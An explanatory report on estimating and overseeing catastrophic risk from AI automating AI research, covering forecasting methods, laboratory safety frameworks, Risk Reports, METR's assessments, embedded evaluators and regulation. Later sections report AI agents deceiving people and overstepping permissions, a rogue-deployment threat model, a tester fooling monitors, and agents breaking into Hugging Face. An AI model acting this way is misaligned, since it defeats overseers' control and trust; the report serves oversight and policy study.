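Clymer and colleagues call AI capabilities catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. Both parts are needed, because a takeover of the state might kill few people and a pandemic might leave governments intact. But an assessor who wants a single measure of severity would have to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a government.

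Deaths are the easiest harm to define, but a bloodless seizure of power would have zero severity if measured by deaths alone. Economic loss covers more kinds of damage and is easier to compare with past disasters, but it has no sensible value for human extinction, which would leave nobody to bear the loss. Neither scale measures whether people could recover. An assessor could add an estimate of recovery time in years, with a separate category for permanent harms, including the final outcome in Carlsmith's chain.

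Averaging the severity of all possible outcomes creates another problem, as these invented figures show.

| Deaths | Probability | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 8 million |

The average is about 8 million deaths, although nobody dies in almost 89 per cent of the possible futures. More than 99.8 per cent of the average comes from the last row, extinction, which is also the outcome whose probability has the least evidence behind it. If that probability were 0.01 per cent instead, the average would fall to about 0.8 million.

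A simulation can easily miss this row. If an assessor drew 1,000 futures at random from the table, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none included extinction. If none did, the average would be around 10,000 deaths, about 800 times too low.

An assessor can avoid both problems by reporting the probability of reaching each level of harm. In this example, the chance of at least a thousand deaths is 11.1 per cent, the chance of at least a million is 1.1 per cent, and the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent. A reader who distrusts the extinction figure can subtract it from the other two and still use them.

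## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, and other links in a risk model also lack data, so assessors have to rely on people's judgement. Expert elicitation collects these judgements in a structured way, so that everyone answers the same question and others can later check how accurate the answers were.

### How structured elicitation works

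The organiser of a survey first writes a question that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. METR (2025) tried to write one about a tripling of the pace of AI progress, for a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. To answer the question, someone would have to decide how much extra computing power an old model would need to match a new one. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so METR's definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value.

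Participants first answer alone, so that they don't simply follow the most senior person. They then read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was more elaborate than most such exercises. According to Rose Hadshar, 169 forecasters went through four stages over four months, with incentives both to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons.

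The organiser then combines the answers. If five people answer 0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 60 per cent, the median is 3 per cent and the mean is about 15 per cent, most of which comes from one person. Neither figure shows how much people disagree or how uncertain each person is. In the institute's regular panel of AI experts, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between people accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

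Once the outcome is known, the organiser can score each forecast. A common measure is the Brier score,

score = (p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is 0.2 but reports q expects a score of 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q², which is lowest when q is 0.2, so honesty pays. After many questions, the organiser can give more weight to people with good scores.

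Forecasts about events in 2100 can't yet be checked against outcomes, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Such rewards encourage accuracy only if careful thought brings people closer to the truth. Otherwise they encourage people to guess what the group will say.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

In METR's pilot, eight experts gave the tripling a median probability of 20 per cent, and ten superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. METR then asked both groups for their probabilities if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent and the experts' to 20.5 per cent, which closed most of the gap. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Seeing whether AI systems succeed at the month-long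 projects could therefore settle much of the disagreement, and knowing this is more useful than either median.

METR asked experts and superforecasters about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18 per cent for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI progress, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level general AI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on this, and they doubted that such AI would have such drastic effects, citing physical barriers and human intervention. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

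The research project AI Impacts has surveyed much larger samples, though with a vaguer question. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when asked how likely this argument is to be "broadly correct", the median respondent chose the band from 41 to 60 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

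*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 per cent of respondents in 2016 thought the argument likely to be correct, 21 per cent thought the chances about even, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely. That median was therefore at the very bottom of the "about even" band, and about half of respondents, possibly a majority, were sceptical.

The surveys also asked what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years later. In 2023, the median for thirty years later was 60 per cent. Many researchers evidently took the feedback seriously but did not expect it to work within two years.

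Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on AI Impacts' newest survey round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2098. Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

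Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the same round, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent even before the event began.

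Interviews record reasons that a survey leaves out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven of them worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Field's later account of the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), counts 21 people who clearly addressed whether present trends would be enough for AI systems to match the labour of human AI researchers. Twelve of them expected scaling to continue until that happened.

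Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed some doubt that improvements would compound. The most common reason for doubting they would do so soon was that general intelligence may need a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or research taste. Even experienced researchers can't reliably tell in advance which idea will change a field, so there are no quick checks for training a model to have such ideas, as there are for code. Some interviewees thought that producing ideas was easy and that AI's main weakness was telling good ones from bad. Others pointed to shortages of computing power or data.

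Twenty of the 25 nevertheless named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least eleven people (20 + 16 − 25) must have both named it and doubted the feedback, which is consistent because a person can rank a danger as severe without thinking it probable.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have watched progress up close, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have reasons to exaggerate. Academics told Field and colleagues that their peers might ridicule them for raising the subject. A poll's result could therefore depend heavily on how many people it included from each group.

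### Why nobody should average these figures

Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast is about yet another event, an AI model that fully trains its successor. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers on when recursive self-improvement would arrive, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Who answered | What the figure describes | Figure |
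| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, for METR | Chance that effective compute grows three times as fast over two years, before 2029 | 20% and 8% |
| 299 AI researchers in 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% |
| 21 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues | Share who expected scaling to produce AI that matches human AI researchers | 57% |
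| Jack Clark | Chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | over 60% |
| 103 researchers, reported by Playtech | Share who thought recursive self-improvement already existed | 26% |

The figures of 20, 50, 57 and 60 per cent measure different things, so their average, about 47 per cent, isn't the probability of anything. The 57 per cent is a share of people, each of whom could have been barely convinced or almost certain. The figure for the argument has no date and applies only if AI already does nearly all research. The Cybernews respondents probably disagreed about what the term meant as well as about the facts, since 3 per cent thought AI would never reach a stage that 26 per cent thought it had already reached.

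Even the two forecasts with similar dates can have different outcomes. METR's two-year period has to begin by January 2027. If an AI model trained its successor in December 2028 and progress then accelerated sharply, Clark's forecast would come true, but the acceleration would come too late for METR's question.

A modeller can instead use each figure for the link it describes, but must not count the same uncertainty twice. METR's 20 per cent already allows for the chance that AI never automates research. Multiplying it by Clark's 60 per cent would count that chance again and make the result too low.

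### The forecasters' record

Panels have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An earlier study had found the same for both experts and superforecasters on three other benchmarks.

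The miss is smaller than it looks. A reader of the article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, although none had solved more than one.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80 per cent reliability on METR's scale by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. For the median forecast to be right, that length could grow by less than 20 minutes in the remaining seven months.

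These errors are a reason to expect automation sooner than the panel does. They are weaker evidence about harm, because AI agents have done worse on real work inside laboratories than on benchmarks.

Forecasts of extinction have no track record to check, and debate has done little to reduce disagreement about them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. According to the tournament's own report, few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

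Experimental results may narrow disagreement more than argument does. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked forecasters about a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices with laboratory biology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Some of this narrowing may come from imitating the other forecasts rather than from the results.

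### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

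Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, had already argued in more detail against using such figures in policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class, but extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither offers much evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI.

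A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because they understand the physics. AI has no comparable theory, which makes forecasting difficult. For example, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improving the model moved its developers' median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years, and changed their views more than new evidence did.

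That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't establish the kind of record on rare events that might lead people to trust a forecaster's judgement. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the two answer different sets of questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using the Brier score, and about a hundred million using a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

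Those numbers exaggerate the problem. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough, because most of the luck would cancel out. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand would be enough. The main obstacle is that nobody has a thousand resolved questions about comparable AI disasters, and no scoring rule can make up for that missing reference class.

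Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't justify costly restrictions with these figures. One reply is that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by a tenth of its value. The measure is worth its cost if

p × 0.1 × $1 trillion > $1 billion, so p > 1 per cent.

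A government that rejects the measure on grounds of cost is acting as if p were below 1 per cent. A doctoral researcher, commenting on an essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus, therefore recommends finding the decision threshold before estimating any probability. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued that if the risk is so uncertain, those two writers can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

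Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is. The reply about implied probabilities is also limited, because needing a number doesn't make the available ones reliable. If estimates run from 0.25 to 12 per cent, they fall on both sides of the 1 per cent threshold and can't settle the decision. If the measure cost only $10 million, the threshold would be 0.01 per cent, and every estimate in that range would justify the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

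### Links that forecasters can be scored on

The other reply is to ask only about events that will soon resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but they warn about how the questions define those milestones. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

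For the four-link chain in the worked example, an organiser could ask questions such as these:

| Link | Question for the coming year | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI largely automates AI research | What share of research tasks lasting four to eight hours will a laboratory's agents complete? | The laboratory's task records, on a fixed mix of tasks |
| The feedback can sustain an acceleration | How much faster will teams with the newest model finish their projects than teams with the previous one? | A randomised trial of successive models |
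| The acceleration becomes large | How far will the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise? | Epoch AI's published scores |
| Safeguards fail | What share of planted sabotage attempts will a laboratory's monitoring miss? | A test in a copy of the research environment |

The questions about automation and feedback measure those links almost directly. A year's rise in the index can show that an acceleration has started but not where it will stop, and tests with planted sabotage today are only a rough guide to how safeguards would perform during a large acceleration. Forecasters who did well on all four questions would deserve more trust in their forecasts of next year's answers, but not necessarily in their forecasts of extinction.

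An organiser can still connect the two kinds of question by asking for conditional forecasts. Before the sabotage test, for example, each participant would write down their probability of a catastrophe if the monitoring missed 5 per cent of the attempts, and again if it missed 50 per cent. If someone gave the same answer in both cases, the test couldn't change their mind, and the organiser could look for a test that would.

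## Who assesses the risk now

Without a laboratory's help, an organiser could settle only one of those four questions, the one about the Epoch Capabilities Index. The companies that build the models also hold most of the other evidence about AI research automation, and they make most of the official judgements about the risk. Outside assessors gained much more access during 2026, though by agreement with the companies rather than by law.

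### The laboratories' thresholds

The leading laboratories publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they look for in their models and the precautions each capability would require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all list the ability to do AI research, but they set different thresholds for it.

| Framework | What would cross the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI compresses two years of progress into one |
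| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" level | AI helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| The same, "Critical" level | A research agent outperforms human scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost |

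Each company judges for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

Whether progress has doubled can depend on the baseline. The threshold in Anthropic's policy refers to years of progress, but in August 2026 the company also compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, according to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull. Suppose that ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI this year's progress would have been only 80 per cent of last year's. If actual progress is 1.6 times last year's, AI has doubled the pace, but the company has made only 1.6 years of progress in one year, measured at last year's rate.

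Confirming that progress has crossed a threshold based on pace can also take a long time. In the 17-month time course calculated from the estimates of Chan, Winter and colleagues, the first twelve-month period to contain two years of software progress ends in month 15, when progress is already running at about five times its original pace. If Anthropic waited for a full year of evidence, it would confirm the doubling long after the pace had doubled.

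OpenAI's fivefold criterion would be even slower. In the same time course, the pace passes fivefold in month 15 and tenfold about two months later, so the acceleration would be over before several months of confirmation were complete. OpenAI measures from 2024, which would make the pace pass fivefold somewhat earlier. The company's alternative criterion, a research agent better than human scientists, avoids the delay because OpenAI could test for it directly.

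### One judgement, from evidence to rating

Anthropic explains its judgements in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and updates in the system cards for new models. It piloted the format in 2025 with a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which one of its own teams and METR reviewed (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic argued in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, in AI or any other field, was very low. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer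 as a no.

By the formula for a clean record, if twenty randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to 14 per cent of the whole staff might still think that it could. METR also had a more basic objection, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before automating all of it. Even if every employee had correctly answered no, the survey would have left that part of the risk unexamined.

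METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports, since the model's release, that the model had automated a key field. METR also wrote a second review that anticipated the corrections Anthropic planned to make to its report. This updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

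The evidence that persuaded METR takes months to accumulate. By the time METR published its review on 8 May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. A laboratory deciding whether it can safely use a new model in its own research cannot wait for a public record, and a model it never releases will not have one.

By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as low rather than very low. According to Webull, the company judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, so its models remained below the threshold. It was less confident of this than before because models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for the results to reflect further improvement. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

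METR's November estimate suggests that margin may be narrow. Anthropic's overall pace, at about twice its earlier level, would just reach a twofold threshold, but the part due to AI, at about 1.8 times, would fall just short. If AI's share of the acceleration is the same across METR's whole range, AI alone accounts for anything from about 1.2 to 2.6 times, so one could reasonably argue either that the threshold has been reached or that it hasn't.

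Anthropic may soon have to decide. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

### Ratings without probabilities

No laboratory appears to publish a probability of catastrophe from AI research automation. Anthropic uses words such as "low" and "very low", which readers can interpret very differently. The average product in the worked example with four links was about 5 per cent, which someone could call low in ordinary speech, although few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

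A one-word rating also fails to separate the best estimate from the uncertainty around it. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the danger that models act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a September system card for two newer models, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. If the company had given a numerical estimate with a range, readers would have known whether it had only widened the range or had also raised its central estimate.

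*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the August report's account of misalignment as formalised and its accounts of automated research and of chemical and biological weapons as less so. An outsider would therefore have more trouble finding separate links to estimate for automated research, the danger that most directly concerns recursive self-improvement, than for misalignment.

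Anthropic assesses both the total risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add when other companies are building similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* welcomes this. Both figures are useful, but marginal risks can mislead readers who consider one company at a time. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if four laboratories continue, and 4.7 per cent if any one of them stops. Each could truthfully report that it adds only 0.3 percentage points. The four figures would add up to 1.2 points, less than a quarter of the total, because most of the risk would remain if any one laboratory stopped.

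Companies can also discover that an earlier rating was wrong. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its assessment for some chemical and biological risks after disclosing an unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety filter. A similar unnoticed gap in the monitoring of research agents could make a rating for automated research wrong. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can ask for an outside review of the Risk Report, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August edition.

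### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during February and March 2026. It assesses whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models internally.

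METR divided this question into three conditions that would all have to hold, like the inputs to an AND gate in a fault tree: agents are able to start a rogue deployment, they attempt one, and the company's safeguards fail.

METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's moves.

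On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions, either to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken drastic action to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on tests of a model's tendency to misbehave and relied more on incidents, including some the companies had reported to it privately.

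A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model to test the safeguards. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Today's models are easier to catch than the researcher was, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitoring software can read it.

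METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Events at OpenAI were a partial test of METR's conclusion. The agents that later broke into Hugging Face posted their first unauthorised message on 12 May, a week before METR published the report. Staff saw warning signs but did not connect them until July. This is consistent with the conclusion, which ruled out hiding only from an *active* investigation, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on someone investigating.

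The report is the closest thing so far to an outside estimate of the safeguards link, although it gives no probabilities and describes agents working at the present pace of research. METR thinks repeating such company-wide assessments at intervals is more promising than assessing each model when it is publicly released. An assessor who waits for the release could miss months in which the model was already doing research.

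### Government testers and public data

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models, some before release, but relies on the companies' cooperation. In August 2026 it published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing.

Epoch AI relies mostly on public data, so it can track the pace of progress across the industry without the companies' permission. But public data cannot show how much of a laboratory's research is done by its unreleased models.

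Anthropic also uses Epoch AI's definitions, measuring automation on a scale that Epoch AI developed. On this scale, AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August uses this definition but relies on the company's own ratings. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. Even an accurate figure would therefore not show how well people oversaw the work.

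### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. By late November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements for a more limited arrangement.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had moved into its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the METR employees can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. To protect this information, the team works separately from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

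OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz gives the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and these can be compared with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
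| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories of information, fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| What the evaluators can say about removals | Whether they consider them excessive | How they affect the conclusions |

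Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that was never written down, such as why a manager overruled a warning.

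Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, because OpenAI grants only the access each assessment needs. Early in its relationship with the evaluators, in October, OpenAI also dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If the remaining staff believe those two, they may withhold information that the contracts allow them to share with evaluators.

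Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four concern safeguards, and none would help estimate whether the feedback from better models to faster research is strong enough to sustain itself.

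METR's broader brief at Anthropic could include that question, but Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. An outsider would need these figures, among others, to calculate the return to research, so METR might be able to publish a conclusion about acceleration but not all the numbers behind it.

The other is the design of the models. METR's Frontier Risk Report used information about model architecture to establish that the best models had to write out their reasoning on hard problems. At Anthropic, architecture is one of the few subjects the embedded team can't normally access, along with customer data and privileged legal communications. The company fears leaks, since evaluators may also work with its competitors. It intends to share architectural details, with internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A new design that let models reason without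 writing anything down would seem to be such a case, but the evaluators would depend on Anthropic to tell them about it.

Some outside evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

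The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a test Accenture would probably fail. Anthropic has also said that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally.

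METR has staff at Anthropic under an agreement with the company. Anthropic compares this arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. A bank can't remove its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The public doesn't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

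California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe than most research on the subject. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of dangerous behaviour, including a model's escape from its developer's control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, by Clymer and colleagues, discusses tens of millions of deaths. A company that followed the SB 53 definition would have to consider much smaller accidents, for which evidence is also more likely to exist.

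But the law doesn't specify what an assessment of internal use has to measure. A company could submit one without reporting how much of its research is done by AI, how quickly its algorithms are improving or how it divides its research budget. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

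In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code requires signatories to assess severe risks, including loss of control. Many of the Act's duties take effect when a company places a model on the European market, and it is less clear how they apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

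Chan and colleagues reviewed these three sets of rules, together with studies of internal deployment by Kwon and Casper and by Pistillo. They concluded that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI in AI research or don't name the indicators that companies should report. SB 53, for example, covers internal use but doesn't name the indicators.

Rules that apply only on public release have the first problem, because they would not cover a model that is never released, even if it did much of the work of building its successor. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that the laboratories had not released. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model called "Model 2", which Axios described as apparently more powerful than the company's best Mythos model.

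Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to send standard reports to government bodies and outside auditors. The reports would include much of what Cunningham and colleagues asked laboratories to publish, along with measures of automation and oversight like those in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Companies would also have to explain how they decide to expand internal use of a model.

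The strictest requirements would apply only to companies whose models are the most capable at AI research. Identifying those companies is hard because a regulator would need some of the same data to do it. Anthropic (2026) proposed a simpler test in its June policy framework. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending criterion matters because a company could run a large automated research programme while selling very little.

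### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord signalled that the government would not regulate for now.

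An auditor hired under the accord would face technical limits as well as legal ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that researchers can infer much from test results beyond the settings in which they test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that tests become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to many agents working together. Groups of agents increasingly do automated AI research, so it is among the hardest things to evaluate.

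The accord also left open who should pay the evaluators, how much access they should have and whom they should report to, as CNBC noted. Anthropic promised to propose ways for governments to support evaluators' access, funding and independence by 15 December 2026. It set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish policy options for addressing the pace of AI development, or to explain why it had decided not to.

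## The case for open risk assessment and the case against

A laboratory could open its risk assessment to outsiders in four ways. It could publish its method, meaning the steps and formulas that lead to an estimate. It could publish the data that go into those formulas. It could keep the data confidential but let independent reviewers examine them. Or it could let someone else decide the estimate and publish it whether or not the laboratory agrees.

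A company can publish its risk data, give outsiders access to it, or give them authority over the assessment, and it can do one without the others. METR sees almost as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors and can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic still decides whether its models have crossed the threshold in its own policy. Most objections to openness are about publishing data. The best arguments for openness support independent access and authority, and neither requires a company to make its confidential figures public.

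### The argument and its premises

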